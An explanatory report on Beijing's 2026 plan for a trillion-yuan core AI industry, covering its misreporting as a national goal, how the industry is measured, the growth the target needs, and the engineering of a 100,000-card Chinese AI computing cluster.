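# Beijing's plan for a one-trillion-yuan AI industry within two years

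## What Beijing announced, and why it is not a target for all of China

On 5 January 2026 the municipal government of Beijing presented a plan to grow the city's core artificial intelligence (AI) industry from about 450 billion yuan to more than 1 trillion yuan (about 142.5 billion US dollars) in roughly two years. The plan covers only Beijing, a city of about 22 million people, though several news outlets reported it as a goal for all of China. It cannot be a national target because China's core AI industry had already exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, as reported in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

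Chinese officials use "core AI industry" to mean firms whose main products are AI itself, such as chips, computing, models, AI software and AI devices, though the boundary varies from one agency to another. The trillion-yuan figure refers to "industry scale", the usual Chinese headline measure, which is normally closer to total revenue than to value added (revenue minus bought-in inputs, the measure that adds up to GDP). Reaching it would therefore not necessarily make AI a fifth of Beijing's economy, even though the city's GDP is above 5 trillion yuan.

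### How the error arose

Xinhua's original English report, *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026), was accurate. But it opened with "Beijing aims", and English-language news so often uses "Beijing" to mean the Chinese government that a hurried editor could easily read it that way here. The report also ended with a paragraph on China's AI sector as a whole.

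A day later, the Associated Press of Pakistan ran nearly the same text, jointly credited to the Emirati agency WAM, under the title *China targets $142.5 billion AI industry within 02 years*. In this version, "The People's Republic of China" replaced "Beijing", but the rest of the sentence was unchanged, so it presented a national goal as a way to strengthen the standing of "China's capital city". The only official in the story still worked for the municipality. The website Sherepost attributed the announcement to "Chinese authorities" and dated it 7 January, two days after it was actually made.

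A national plan, separate from the city's, came out in the same week, which may have added to the confusion. Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026) reports that eight central government departments had issued a plan for AI in manufacturing, whose goals include a secure and reliable supply of core AI technologies by 2027.

A national target of 1 trillion yuan would have required no growth, because China's core AI industry already exceeded that amount in 2025. Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported the figure from a national industry conference held ten days before the Beijing announcement. Beijing's industry, however, would have to more than double, which would bring it close by early 2028 to the size of all of China's in 2025. The industry ministry estimates the national figure at more than 750 billion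 yuan for the first half of 2026 alone, according to 央视新闻's *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026), which reported on a November press conference.

### The conference and the nine actions

The city presented the plan at a conference on building Beijing into an AI "innovation hub", which the organisers billed as the city's first AI meeting of 2026. The speaker who set out the details was Yang Xiuling, head of the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform, the city's economic planning office. 王 (2026), a reporter for the newspaper China City News, gives a detailed account of the speech. Yang named nine lines of work, or "actions". In plain words they are:

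1. Original research in AI theory and core technology.
2. A self-reliant computing base, meaning Chinese AI chips and the software that runs on them.
3. A larger supply of high-quality data.
4. Use of AI across all sectors.
5. AI for science, with the aim of changing how researchers work.
6. Embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body, chiefly robots), along the whole chain of the industry.
7. Better conditions for innovation. Xinhua mentions top talent and long-term capital, which presumably belong here.
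8. Open-source software, and openness more generally.
9. Safety and governance.

The numerical targets cover computing, data, applications, money and companies. Yang also called for much stronger original research and a world-leading level in AI for science and embodied AI (robots), but gave no figures for these goals. There are no numerical targets for safety and governance either.

### The targets

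| Target | Starting point in 2025 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing self-reliance "basically" achieved | No figure | The city can secure its own computing power; no threshold defines "basically" |
| A domestic computing cluster of the 100,000-card class | No figure | A card is one AI accelerator board; English reports usually write "chip" |
| Over 100 petabytes of new high-quality data | No figure | One petabyte is a million gigabytes |
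| Over 100 benchmark AI applications | No figure | Showcase projects for others to follow |
| Over 200 billion yuan in industrial investment funds | No figure | Funds of all kinds that gather in the city, which is not the same as city spending |
| Over 10 new listed AI companies | Nearly 60 | Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange |
| Over 20 new AI unicorns | About 40 | Private companies worth 1 billion US dollars or more |
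| Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan | About 450 billion yuan | Industry scale, not value added |

Both columns of figures come from 王's report, which gives no starting value for five of the eight targets. Two details also changed in the English translation. Yang said "about two years", but Xinhua wrote "within two years". A cluster of the "100,000-card class" became one of "over 100,000 chips", though the Chinese wording arguably allows for somewhat fewer.

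Yang gave no exact deadline, but two years from January 2026 is around the start of 2028. The natural test of the one-trillion-yuan target is the figure for the full year 2027. The city should have an estimate by early 2028, since it had one for 2025 ready at the announcement.

Yang used the verb "hope" for all of these results, and the city government has much more control over some than others. It can help finance a cluster and name a hundred projects as benchmarks, but it cannot decide what investors will pay for a start-up, let alone what some 2,500 firms will sell.

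### What kind of document this is

A Chinese action plan sets tasks and targets for a few years. It is not a law and does not oblige any company to grow. City departments usually write such plans, often jointly, and then carry out their own parts.

The city's previous plan of this kind, the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), shows what a complete text looks like. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English. Yang's commission wrote the plan with the city's economy and technology departments, and they finished it in July 2024 and published it eight days later. Nearly every task names the office responsible. For example, the Bureau of Economy and Information Technology handles robots, and the health and medical insurance authorities handle medical AI. Under the plan's funding section, teams compete for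 the main projects, and the city pays a share of the investment, up to 50 million yuan.

Nothing comparable seems to be public for the 2026 plan. On 2 February the Beijing Municipal Government published *A Visual Guide to Beijing's Action Plan for Building an AI Innovation* (2026), which is a single image. A full text may well exist inside the administration. Pan Pengdan of the China Information Association, an industry body, described to 王 a programme within the plan that is not in Yang's list of targets. It is to improve FlagOS, an open-source software layer meant to let one program run on many makes of AI chip. But with only the speech and the image available, outsiders cannot tell which office is responsible for which target, or whether the 200 billion yuan includes funds that already existed.

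### The five-year plan above it

China's main planning document is the five-year plan. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030 and has national, city and sector versions. Beijing's version is 北京市人民政府's *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), which the city's legislature approved on 29 January 2026, three weeks after Yang's speech.

The document contains a table of 29 indicators, each labeled "expected" or "binding". An expected target is one that the government expects the market to reach, with official encouragement. A binding target is an obligation on the government itself. Eleven of the 29 are binding, including limits on water use, the resident population and fine-particle pollution. Economic growth of 4.5 to 5 percent a year is an expected target. The table does not include the size of the AI industry.

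The plan's running text commits the city to making AI a new trillion-yuan industry cluster. It sets no two-year deadline, only the plan's general horizon of 2030, and a "cluster" may include more firms than the "core industry" in the January speech. The plan also calls for a large domestic computing cluster without specifying the number of cards.

Later documents follow the same pattern. 北京市人民政府's *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划*, the plan for the city's industrial system, has 16 indicators. Fifteen are expected and one, on industrial carbon emissions, is binding. Again, none measures the AI industry. In September the Bureau of Economy and Information Technology presented a plan for high-end industry up to 2030, and the bureau's research director, Wu Zhiquan, expressed hope that AI and green industry would each grow into a trillion-yuan cluster, according to 新京报's *北京发布“十五五”时期高精尖产业发展规划和数字经济发展规划* (2026).

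The one-trillion-yuan goal therefore has two deadlines, an earlier one in the January action plan and a later one in the five-year plan. The city has not dropped the goal. In November, *新质生产力大咖说·AI季｜AI之城* (2026), a video programme from People's Daily Online (人民网), still presented Beijing as sprinting towards it. But if the core industry stood at 800 billion yuan at the start of 2028, officials could truthfully say the five-year plan was on course.

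### Who carries it out, and what follows a miss

Beijing passes the work down partly through yearly goals. For 2026 the city wants an AI industry of more than 550 billion yuan, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). That would leave most of the growth needed to reach one trillion yuan for 2027.

Beijing also works through its districts. Under the five-year plan, Haidian, the university and technology district in the north-west, is the core of the AI industry, and the other districts are to develop their own specialities. City measures of 23 July 2026 on AI agents require each district to identify a priority, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing in H1* (2026).

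Some districts have set numerical targets in line with the city's plan. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a manufacturing zone in the south-east also known as Yizhuang, aims to gather a thousand core AI businesses within two years, according to GMT8 Press' *Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area releases the construction plan of the city* (2026). In July its leadership added the goal of a core AI industry of more than 200 billion yuan by 2030, as 池 (2026) reports in *北京经开区发布“人工智能+”行动路线图*. Shijingshan, a former steelmaking district in the west, wants to build an "AI innovation block" and is also working towards 2030. Its draft plan for public comment, 北京市石景山区科学技术委员会's *石景山区“十五五”时期人工智能产业发展规划* (2026), refers to the city's hub goal. District planners have evidently adopted the city's ambition more readily than its two-year deadline.

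The closest thing to a rule on missed targets is the implementation chapter of the city's five-year plan. Departments split the main indicators into annual targets, track them, and remind and press those who fall behind. Progress is audited and also evaluated every year, at mid-term and at the end, with the evaluation results going to the city's Party committee, its government and the standing committee of its legislature. The city is only "exploring" whether to link results to the appraisal of officials and the performance ratings of departments. The chapter sets no penalty for missing an expected target, and it applies to the five-year plan and the sector plans beneath it, so it is unclear whether it covers an action plan. Officials who miss the target would probably face embarrassment, and their careers might suffer somewhat, but the city could quietly change the date with little consequence.

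### Earlier plans, and where the city started

Beijing has set AI targets before and beaten the main one. The first of the recent plans, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), came out in May 2023. It called for a core industry of 300 billion yuan by 2025 and growth of at least 10 percent a year, according to the official drafting note, 北京市科学技术委员会's *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*. The core industry passed that target a year early, reaching nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City” with Core Industries Worth Nearly RMB* (2025), and the estimate for 2025 was one and a half times the target. The 2023 plan also included a trillion-yuan figure, but for the wider industries that AI was supposed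 to stimulate. The "AI+" plan of 2024 set targets for products instead: three to five foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), 100 good models for particular industries and 1,000 success stories by the end of 2025. This record is encouraging, but the 2023 target was modest, and beating it does not show that Beijing can double the industry in two years.

Beijing already has a strong AI industry, with more than 2,500 firms in 2025. 王 notes that the first Chinese AI chip company and the first Chinese large-model company to go public both came from Beijing, and that Doubao, the most used AI-native app in China, passed 172 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025. According to figures from the city's science commission in 北京青年报's *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026), Beijing has 241 large models registered with the authorities, more than anywhere else in China, and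 about 15,000 AI scholars, 30 percent of the national total.

In July 2026 officials were still quoting the same figures as in January, an industry of more than 450 billion yuan and 40 unicorns (北京日报, *北京AI核心产业规模超4500亿元 AI创新大赛启动*, 2026). The city also says that its firms and its industry each make up about half of the national total. But Xinhua reports the industry minister's national figures for 2025 as more than 6,200 firms and 1.2 trillion yuan, which would give Beijing about 40 percent of the firms and 38 percent of the industry. The city and the ministry are probably counting different things.

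## How the one trillion yuan is counted, and the growth it needs

The city and the industry ministry can report different sizes for the same industry because China has had no common rule for measuring it. Peng Gang, Peng Xiaoxiao and Chen Dandan (2022), in *人工智能统计与核算问题研究*, found no uniform standard for AI accounting in China or abroad, and warned that official statistics had fallen behind the technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has since led work to draft two industry standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). These may become a common rule, but until statisticians everywhere adopt them, each agency can use its own definition.

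The ministry describes the industry broadly. Its guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), divides it into four layers: a foundation layer of computing power, algorithms and data; a framework layer of software tools for building models; a model layer of the large models themselves; and an application layer, which covers the use of AI in particular industries. The application layer's boundary is unclear. A company that sells AI software to hospitals clearly belongs in it, but it is less clear whether a maker of hospital scanners belongs if its machines contain some AI. The ministry wrote the guide to organise technical standards, so it did not have to settle such cases.

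CAICT, which produces the national estimate, puts the core industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 percent, and expects more than 1.2 trillion for 2025 (*人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, 2026). The 2025 figure matches the industry minister's, reported in Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026), so the ministry and CAICT probably use the same count. Neither appears to have published the formula or the list of firms behind it.

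CAICT has, however, broken down the 2025 total. According to China Daily, applications made up 55 percent, the foundation segment 38 percent, and models and frameworks 7 percent. On a total of 1.2 trillion yuan, that is about 660 billion for applications, 456 billion for the foundation and 84 billion for models and frameworks. More than half of the "core" industry is therefore in the segment with the vaguest boundary. An agency that excluded applications would count about 540 billion yuan for the same year.

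The city does not seem to have published a method either. In July 2026 the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, a local research body, put the 2025 figure at about 450 billion yuan in its annual report on the digital economy, according to 金融界's *《北京数字经济发展报告(2025—2026)》发布 2025年人工智能核心产业规模约4500亿元* (2026). City officials had announced the same number in January, and the two may well come from the same calculation.

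### How statisticians choose the firms

Zhu, Geng and He (2026), statisticians at Zhejiang Gongshang University and the research institute of China's National Bureau of Statistics, describe a method in detail in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. They divide the core industry into computing services, data services, algorithms and models, and intelligent devices, and leave the wider use of AI in other industries for later.

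Every Chinese company has a code for its line of business. The statisticians first list the codes that they regard as belonging wholly to AI and count every firm with one of those codes. For the remaining firms, a computer then searches the descriptions of their main business for 110 keywords, such as "deep learning" and "speech recognition". Government departments confirm which of the matching firms really work in AI.

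Both steps can let in many companies. The paper's appendix lists 29 codes for Zhejiang, a rich coastal province south of Shanghai. They include chip design and industrial robots, but also ordinary computer manufacturing, internet access, animation and game content, financial information services and consumer internet platforms. A games company in Zhejiang would count whether or not it used any AI. The keywords include "computer", "database" and "blockchain", so the departments that confirm the candidates have a lot of discretion.

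Zhu and colleagues tried the method on a place they call "Region A". Under industry scale, they report the number of firms, which rose 14.7 percent in 2024, and the firms' operating revenue, which rose 11.6 percent. This supports reading "scale" as revenue. Revenue in Region A grew at less than half the 24 percent that CAICT estimates nationally. Total profit fell 2.1 percent, and computing services made a loss. Region A may simply be a slow region, but its results show that an industry can grow in scale without growing in profit.

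### Why one trillion yuan of scale is much less in GDP

Revenue counts the same yuan several times. Suppose that a chip designer sells chips for 10 billion yuan to a server maker, which sells the finished servers for 15 billion to a computing company, which then earns 20 billion by renting them out. If all three firms belong to the core AI industry, its scale is 45 billion yuan. Their combined value added is at most 20 billion, because each firm subtracts what it paid to its suppliers. (For simplicity, the example treats the servers as used up within the year.)

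Beijing's accounts show that the trillion-yuan target cannot sensibly mean value added. The city's GDP was 4,046.8 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026 (新京报, *前三季度北京GDP同比增长5.2%*, 2026). Information services, which cover telecoms, software and the internet, contributed 998.1 billion of this and grew by 8.4 percent (孙 and 张, *北京：319款大模型完成备案，AI推动多行业较快增长*, 2026). At that rate the whole sector produces about 1.33 trillion yuan a year and grows by roughly 100 billion annually, while the AI target requires an extra 550 billion in two years.

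Some of the AI industry, such as chips and robots, belongs to manufacturing instead. But manufacturing is also too small, since Beijing's industry and construction together produced 518.8 billion yuan of value added in the same nine months.

The AI industry's contribution to GDP would depend on how much of the trillion yuan in revenue firms spend on goods and services from suppliers, and the city has given no figure for that. If, for illustration, value added were 30 percent of revenue, the industry would contribute 300 billion yuan, or about 5 percent of Beijing's likely GDP in 2027. That would be far less than the contribution of the city's digital economy as a whole, whose value added exceeded 2.4 trillion yuan in 2025, or 46.4 percent of GDP, according to 金融界.

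### Two national totals for 2024, and Beijing's "half"

National counts differ widely even for a single year. Chen Bing (2025), in the March Xinmin Weekly article *人工智能产业，大爆发*, put China's core AI industry at nearly 600 billion yuan for 2024. CAICT's figure for that year is at least 50% higher. The two figures must differ in what they include or in how their compilers estimated them, because timing cannot explain the gap. CAICT's growth rate implies that the industry had already reached about 726 billion yuan in 2023, more than Chen's figure for 2024.

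| Period | National core AI industry, in billion yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 726 (implied by the 2024 growth rate) | CAICT |
| 2024 | Nearly 600 | Chen |
| 2024 | Over 900 | CAICT |
| 2025 | Over 1,200 | CAICT, and later the ministry |
| First half of 2026 | Over 750 (estimate) | The ministry, in 央视新闻 |

CAICT's own series contains a smaller discrepancy. In August it put 2025 growth at 40 percent, but a rise from 900 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan is only 33 percent. Either the 2025 total was closer to 1.26 trillion yuan, or CAICT had lowered its 2024 figure to about 857 billion. Both are possible because officials nearly always say "over" a round number.

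Beijing's share of the country's AI industry also depends on which national total is used. The city had claimed about half of the industry and its firms, but by November 京报网's *人工智能有张“北京卷”* (2026) put the same 450 billion yuan and 2,500 firms at about 40 percent of the national totals.

The "half" probably came from an out-of-date national total, because Beijing's 450 billion yuan for 2025 is exactly half of the 900 billion that CAICT reported for 2024. The claim about firms fits this explanation too, since 2,500 is half of 5,000, and CAICT counted more than 6,000 firms in China at the end of 2025. In mid-December, three weeks before the city's announcement, Global Times' *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) had already reported both the 900 billion and the 1.2 trillion expected for 2025.

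The city may also have been using a narrower national count, like the one in Xinmin Weekly. If that count had grown by 40 percent in 2025, from 600 billion yuan to 840 billion, Beijing's share would have been 54 percent. "About half" would then be correct by that count, but the city's trillion and the ministry's trillion would measure different things. The November article does not settle this, because it came from the industry ministry's WeChat account and may use the ministry's totals.

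### The growth that the target needs

Beijing's AI industry grew by about 29 percent in 2025, from nearly 350 billion yuan to about 450 billion. To reach 1 trillion yuan in 2027, it must grow to 2.22 times its 2025 size, which requires a much faster average growth rate of 49 percent a year.

The city's goal for 2026, over 550 billion yuan, requires growth of only 22 percent. If the industry just met that goal, it would have to grow by 82 percent in 2027 to reach one trillion.

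| Growth path | 2026, in billion yuan | 2027, in billion yuan | First full year at 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent a year, as in the city's goal for 2026 | 550 | 672 | 2029 |
| 29 percent a year, as in Beijing in 2025 | 579 | 744 | 2029 |
| 40 percent a year, as in China in 2025 | 630 | 882 | 2028 |
| 49 percent a year | 671 | 1,000 | 2027 |
| 22 percent, then 82 percent | 550 | 1,000 | 2027 |

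Even if it grew at the national rate of 40 percent, Beijing would fall 118 billion yuan short of one trillion in 2027, and at its own 2025 rate it would fall 256 billion short. All the slower paths in the table still reach one trillion by 2029, so the five-year plan's 2030 horizon looks comfortable.

The 550 billion goal is probably not the city's forecast. Chinese governments like to set yearly goals they are confident of beating, and this one is written as "over 550 billion". It is also for the "AI industry", without the word "core", although the number makes sense only as a step up from the core industry's 450 billion. Even so, growing at a steady rate to one trillion would require about 670 billion yuan this year, 120 billion more than the goal. Either the officials who wrote the goal were being very cautious, or they did not plan around the two-year deadline.

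Growth could speed up. New revenue might come from computing, models and AI agents, and some of these businesses are growing from a tiny base. But small segments add little to the total even when they grow quickly. In CAICT's figures for 2025, models and frameworks grew by 189 percent nationally but supplied only about 16 percent of the industry's total growth, because they were so small. The foundation segment grew by 59 percent and supplied about half. If Beijing is to grow by 49 percent a year, its large segments will have to grow quickly too, along with the newer ones.

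### What the 2026 figures show

No new total for Beijing seems to have come out by early December 2026, and 京报网 was still using the 2025 figure on 17 November. The industry ministry has a more recent national estimate of more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. But Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that a senior ministry official still cited the 2025 national figure of 1.2 trillion yuan at an industry conference in early December.

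Doubling the half-year figure gives 1.5 trillion yuan for 2026, a rise of 25 percent. This is probably too low, because the second half of the year is normally bigger than the first in a fast-growing industry. If the first half brought in 45 percent of the year's revenue, growth for 2026 would again be close to 40 percent. The ministry gave no figure for the first half of 2025, so the two half-years can't be compared directly.

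The faster China's AI industry grows, the smaller the share of that growth Beijing needs to reach its target. If the national industry grew by 25 percent in both years, it would reach 1,875 billion yuan in 2027, which is 675 billion more than in 2025. Beijing needs 550 billion of new revenue, or about four-fifths of that increase. Its share of the national industry would have to rise from about 38 to 53 percent, while other cities and provinces pursue large AI targets of their own. If the national industry grew by 40 percent a year instead, Beijing would need a little under half of the new revenue, and its share would have to rise only to about 43 percent. The target is therefore much more plausible if AI revenue grows quickly across the country than if Beijing has to gain a much larger share of it.

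Other statistics for Beijing are mixed, but hardware is growing quickly. The manufacture of computers, communications equipment and other electronics grew by more than 40 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to 新京报. The value added of the city's electronics manufacturers grew by 20.2 percent in 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government, so hardware's growth rate may have roughly doubled, although the two categories may not match exactly.

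Services look weaker. Value added in information services rose by 8.4 percent in the first three quarters, whereas software and information technology services had grown by 11 percent in 2025. Revenue in high-technology services rose by only 6.2 percent in the first eight months. AI is one part of these large categories and could be growing much faster than the rest. 孙 and 张 mention fast growth in chip design, data storage and processing, and internet data services, but give no rates. Still, an AI industry adding hundreds of billions of yuan a year in new revenue should noticeably raise growth in the wider categories, and there is little sign of that yet outside hardware.

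City officials prefer to cite measures of activity, such as the 319 generative AI models that developers in Beijing had registered with the authorities by 24 September, up from 225 in April. This shows that many teams are building models, but not whether anyone pays for them. At a briefing in October, the city's planners said that a group of young firms in areas such as coding, cybersecurity and AI agents had passed 10 billion yuan in annualised revenue, according to 新京报's *GDP增5.2%背后 北京做了哪些事？* (2026). If that is their combined revenue, it is impressive for such new companies and equals about 2 percent of the 550 billion yuan that Beijing needs to add.

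### The record of earlier targets

Chinese targets for the size of the AI industry have so far proved too low. The State Council, China's cabinet, set goals in its *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) for the core industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. By CAICT's count, the industry reached three times the 2025 goal in 2025, passing the 2030 goal five years early.

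The lower count in Xinmin Weekly, nearly 600 billion yuan for 2024, also beat the 2025 goal a year early. But the industry reached one trillion yuan early only by CAICT's wider count. The lower count would have had to grow by two-thirds in 2025 to pass that mark. The State Council's plan did not specify which industries or firms belonged to the core, so nobody can now say for certain which count its drafters had in mind.

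Beijing's success with its 2023 plan fits the same pattern. But like that plan, the 2017 national plan required much slower growth than the new target does, about 20 percent a year between 2020 and 2030. Officials also set the 2017 goals years before large language models created demand that planners had not counted on. They set the January 2026 target with that boom already in mind, and it requires 49 percent growth from a far larger base.

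### Reaching one trillion without new activity

Because the industry is so loosely defined, the city could also get closer to its target by widening the definition. Statisticians could add a business code to the list, which would bring in every firm with that code. Departments could approve more of the candidates from a keyword search. A company that had always sold databases could describe itself as an AI company, perhaps to qualify for support, and its whole revenue might then count. Total revenue also rises if a company turns its chip unit into a separate firm and buys the chips from it, although nobody has produced more.

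Beijing could reclassify a large amount of existing revenue as AI revenue. The Zhejiang list covers much of the information-services sector, which in Beijing has a value added of about 1.33 trillion yuan a year, and its revenue must be higher. If the city used such a list, its AI industry would almost certainly have been counted at far above 450 billion yuan, so its present count is probably narrower. If the industry kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would fall 256 billion yuan short of the target, and reclassifying less than a fifth of the sector's revenue would close that gap.

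A few large companies could account for most of the increase. Beijing's AI firms have average revenue of about 180 million yuan (450 billion yuan divided by 2,500 firms), so one company with revenue of 100 billion yuan would add as much to the total as about 550 average ones. Beijing has 32 of China's top 100 internet companies, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Some large groups earn part of their money from AI and the rest from advertising or shopping, and the city has not explained whether it counts all of their revenue, an estimated AI share, or none.

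There is no public evidence that Beijing or any other Chinese government has reclassified firms to meet an AI target. The rival totals for 2024 show only that the choice of boundary can change the result by hundreds of billions of yuan. Zhu and colleagues intend to revise their list as the technology develops, which is reasonable because a software company that now earns most of its money from AI agents has become an AI company, and a 2024 list that excluded it would soon be useless. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether a revision was made to keep the list accurate or to help meet a target.

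New sales and reclassification would look somewhat different in the data, though. New sales would also raise revenue in the wider categories to which AI firms belong, such as software, data services and electronics, whereas reclassifying firms would raise the AI total without affecting the wider ones. A sudden jump in the number or average size of AI firms would also be a reason to look more closely. CAICT's two new standards could make this harder to judge if the city adopts them between now and early 2028. The city would then need to recalculate the 2025 figure of 450 billion yuan under the new standards before anyone could measure the industry's growth.

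## Building a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips

The action plan's target for a domestic computing cluster of the 100,000-card class should be easier to check than the one-trillion-yuan target, because inspectors can count the cards. China already has one such cluster in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, about 600 kilometres south of Beijing. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, completed the cluster, called Sugon 8000, on 10 July 2026. Beijing itself does not appear to have a cluster of that size yet, although companies announced two projects in 2026 that could give it one.

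### Why size matters

The main reason to build such a large cluster is to train large models faster. Engineers estimate the length of a training run with a simple formula:

Training time = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (cards × speed per card × utilisation)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the small units of text or other data it learns from. The six is a standard approximation for the number of operations per parameter per token. Utilisation is the share of the cluster's theoretical speed that goes into useful calculation.

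Huawei's Ascend 950 shows roughly how fast a current Chinese card is. In July Huawei exhibited a supernode, many accelerators joined by very fast links so that they work almost as one machine. Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reports that the supernode's 1,024 cards reach 1 EFLOPS in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. One EFLOPS is 1,000 P, and 1 P is 10^15 operations a second, so each card provides about 0.98 P.

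Suppose that a company wants to train a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Assume a utilisation of 40 percent, roughly what Meta reported for its Llama 3 model in 2024. The run would then take almost a year on 10,000 Ascend 950 cards but only 36 days on 100,000. If utilisation on the larger cluster fell to 20 percent, the run would take 71 days, and the company would have bought ten times as many cards for five times the speed. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the work.)

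A China Telecom manager says a smaller new cluster in Guangdong, with more than 10,000 domestic cards, can cut the time needed to train a trillion-parameter model from a year to about half a year, according to CCTV News' *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026).

### How 100,000 Chinese cards compare with American ones

The number of cards alone is a poor guide to a cluster's computing power. Sugon's 10,240-card system provides just over 5 EFLOPS (Li, *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*, 2025), about half as much per card as Huawei's. A Shenzhen cluster with roughly 10,000 Chinese cards provides 11,000 P, or 11 EFLOPS (Global Times, *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster*, 2026).

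| Cards | Basis of the estimate | Speed per card | Speed of 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon's 10,240-card system | Over 5 EFLOPS, no precision given | About 0.5 P | About 49 EFLOPS |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1 EFLOPS from 1,024 cards in FP8 | About 1 P | About 98 EFLOPS |
| Shenzhen's cluster | 11 EFLOPS from about 10,000 cards, no precision given | About 1.1 P | About 110 EFLOPS |
| Nvidia H100 | Nvidia's own rating in FP8 | About 2 P | About 200 EFLOPS |

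These comparisons are rough because a card works faster on numbers with fewer bits. Huawei's supernode, for example, doubles its speed to 2 EFLOPS when it uses four bits instead of eight. Sugon's cards may look slow partly because the company quotes their speed for numbers with more bits.

The American company xAI started up a cluster of 100,000 H100 cards in Memphis in 2024. A Chinese cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950 cards would have about half the theoretical speed. If both ran at 40 percent utilisation, the Chinese cluster would do 39 EFLOPS of useful work and xAI's about 80. American companies have since built larger clusters with faster chips, so Beijing would not match them by reaching 100,000 cards. The target also sets no minimum speed, so the city could meet it with slow cards.

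### Splitting one model across many cards

No single card can hold a model of this size. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times as much memory for other values. Engineers therefore split the job, usually in several ways at once:

- In data parallelism, each group of cards holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups average the corrections they have calculated for the parameters.
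- In tensor parallelism, several cards share the calculations within one layer of the model and combine their partial results many times in each step.
- In pipeline parallelism, different cards hold different layers, and each passes its results to the next.
- Expert parallelism is for models that consist partly of many specialised sections, or "experts". The experts sit on different cards, and each token travels to the few that process it.

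All of this creates traffic between the cards. If 1,024 cards hold one copy of the trillion-parameter model, each card has about two gigabytes of corrections to average with the other copies, and the usual method sends roughly twice that over the card's network link. A link of 400 gigabits a second carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the exchange takes at least 0.08 seconds. That is tolerable if a step lasts several seconds, and the cards can do part of the exchange while they are still calculating.

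Tensor and expert parallelism put more strain on the network, because cards exchange data in layer after layer and often cannot continue until it arrives. In its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Sugon warns that combining data, tensor and expert parallelism produces large numbers of small messages and many points at which all the cards must wait for one another. The system can easily waste capacity or lock up completely. Sugon wrote the reply in support of a plan to raise up to 8 billion yuan, partly for its next generation of clusters.

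### Links inside and between supernodes

A supernode eases this problem by keeping the cards that exchange the most data close together. Nearly every large computing supplier showed one at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Alibaba Cloud rents out supernodes of 64 cards, TechNode (2026) reports, while Sugon fits 640 into a single cabinet and Huawei now joins 1,024.

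According to Sugon's filing, its next supernode will connect between 32 and 1,024 cards through special switches. The cards' memory will share a single set of addresses, so one card can use data held by another almost as if it were in its own memory. Engineers call this "scaling up". Connecting many supernodes through a more ordinary network, called "scaling out", is slower but can reach far more cards.

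Sugon builds its current 10,240-card clusters by connecting 16 supernodes through scaleFabric, a network it designed. Each link carries 400 gigabits a second, and a message takes 0.9 microseconds end to end. One network can connect more than 110,000 cards, so the Zhengzhou cluster is already close to the limit. Sugon is working on links of 800 and 1,600 gigabits a second and eventually wants to connect a million cards.

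A cluster of good cards may still perform poorly. In an interview with Yang, Dong Longfei, a senior vice president at the chip maker Moore Threads, compared 256 cards to an orchestra of 256 musicians, who may each play well alone but still have to play together. In a second article, *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (2026), Yang quotes a securities analyst who says that the network, cooling, power supply and cabinets in a 100,000-card cluster now cost more than the AI chips.

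### Failures and checkpoints

The cards in a large training run normally work in lockstep, so one broken card can stop all the others. If failures are independent, the average time between stops is the average time between failures for one card divided by the number of cards.

Meta's experience with Llama 3 provides a realistic failure rate. The company reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia cards, which is about one for every 50,000 hours that a card works, or nearly six years. The count includes network and software faults as well as broken cards. Chinese cards may be more or less reliable, but at the same rate a cluster would stop this often:

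| Number of cards | Average time between stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 hours |
| 640 (one Sugon supernode) | 78 hours |
| 10,240 (16 supernodes) | 4.9 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |

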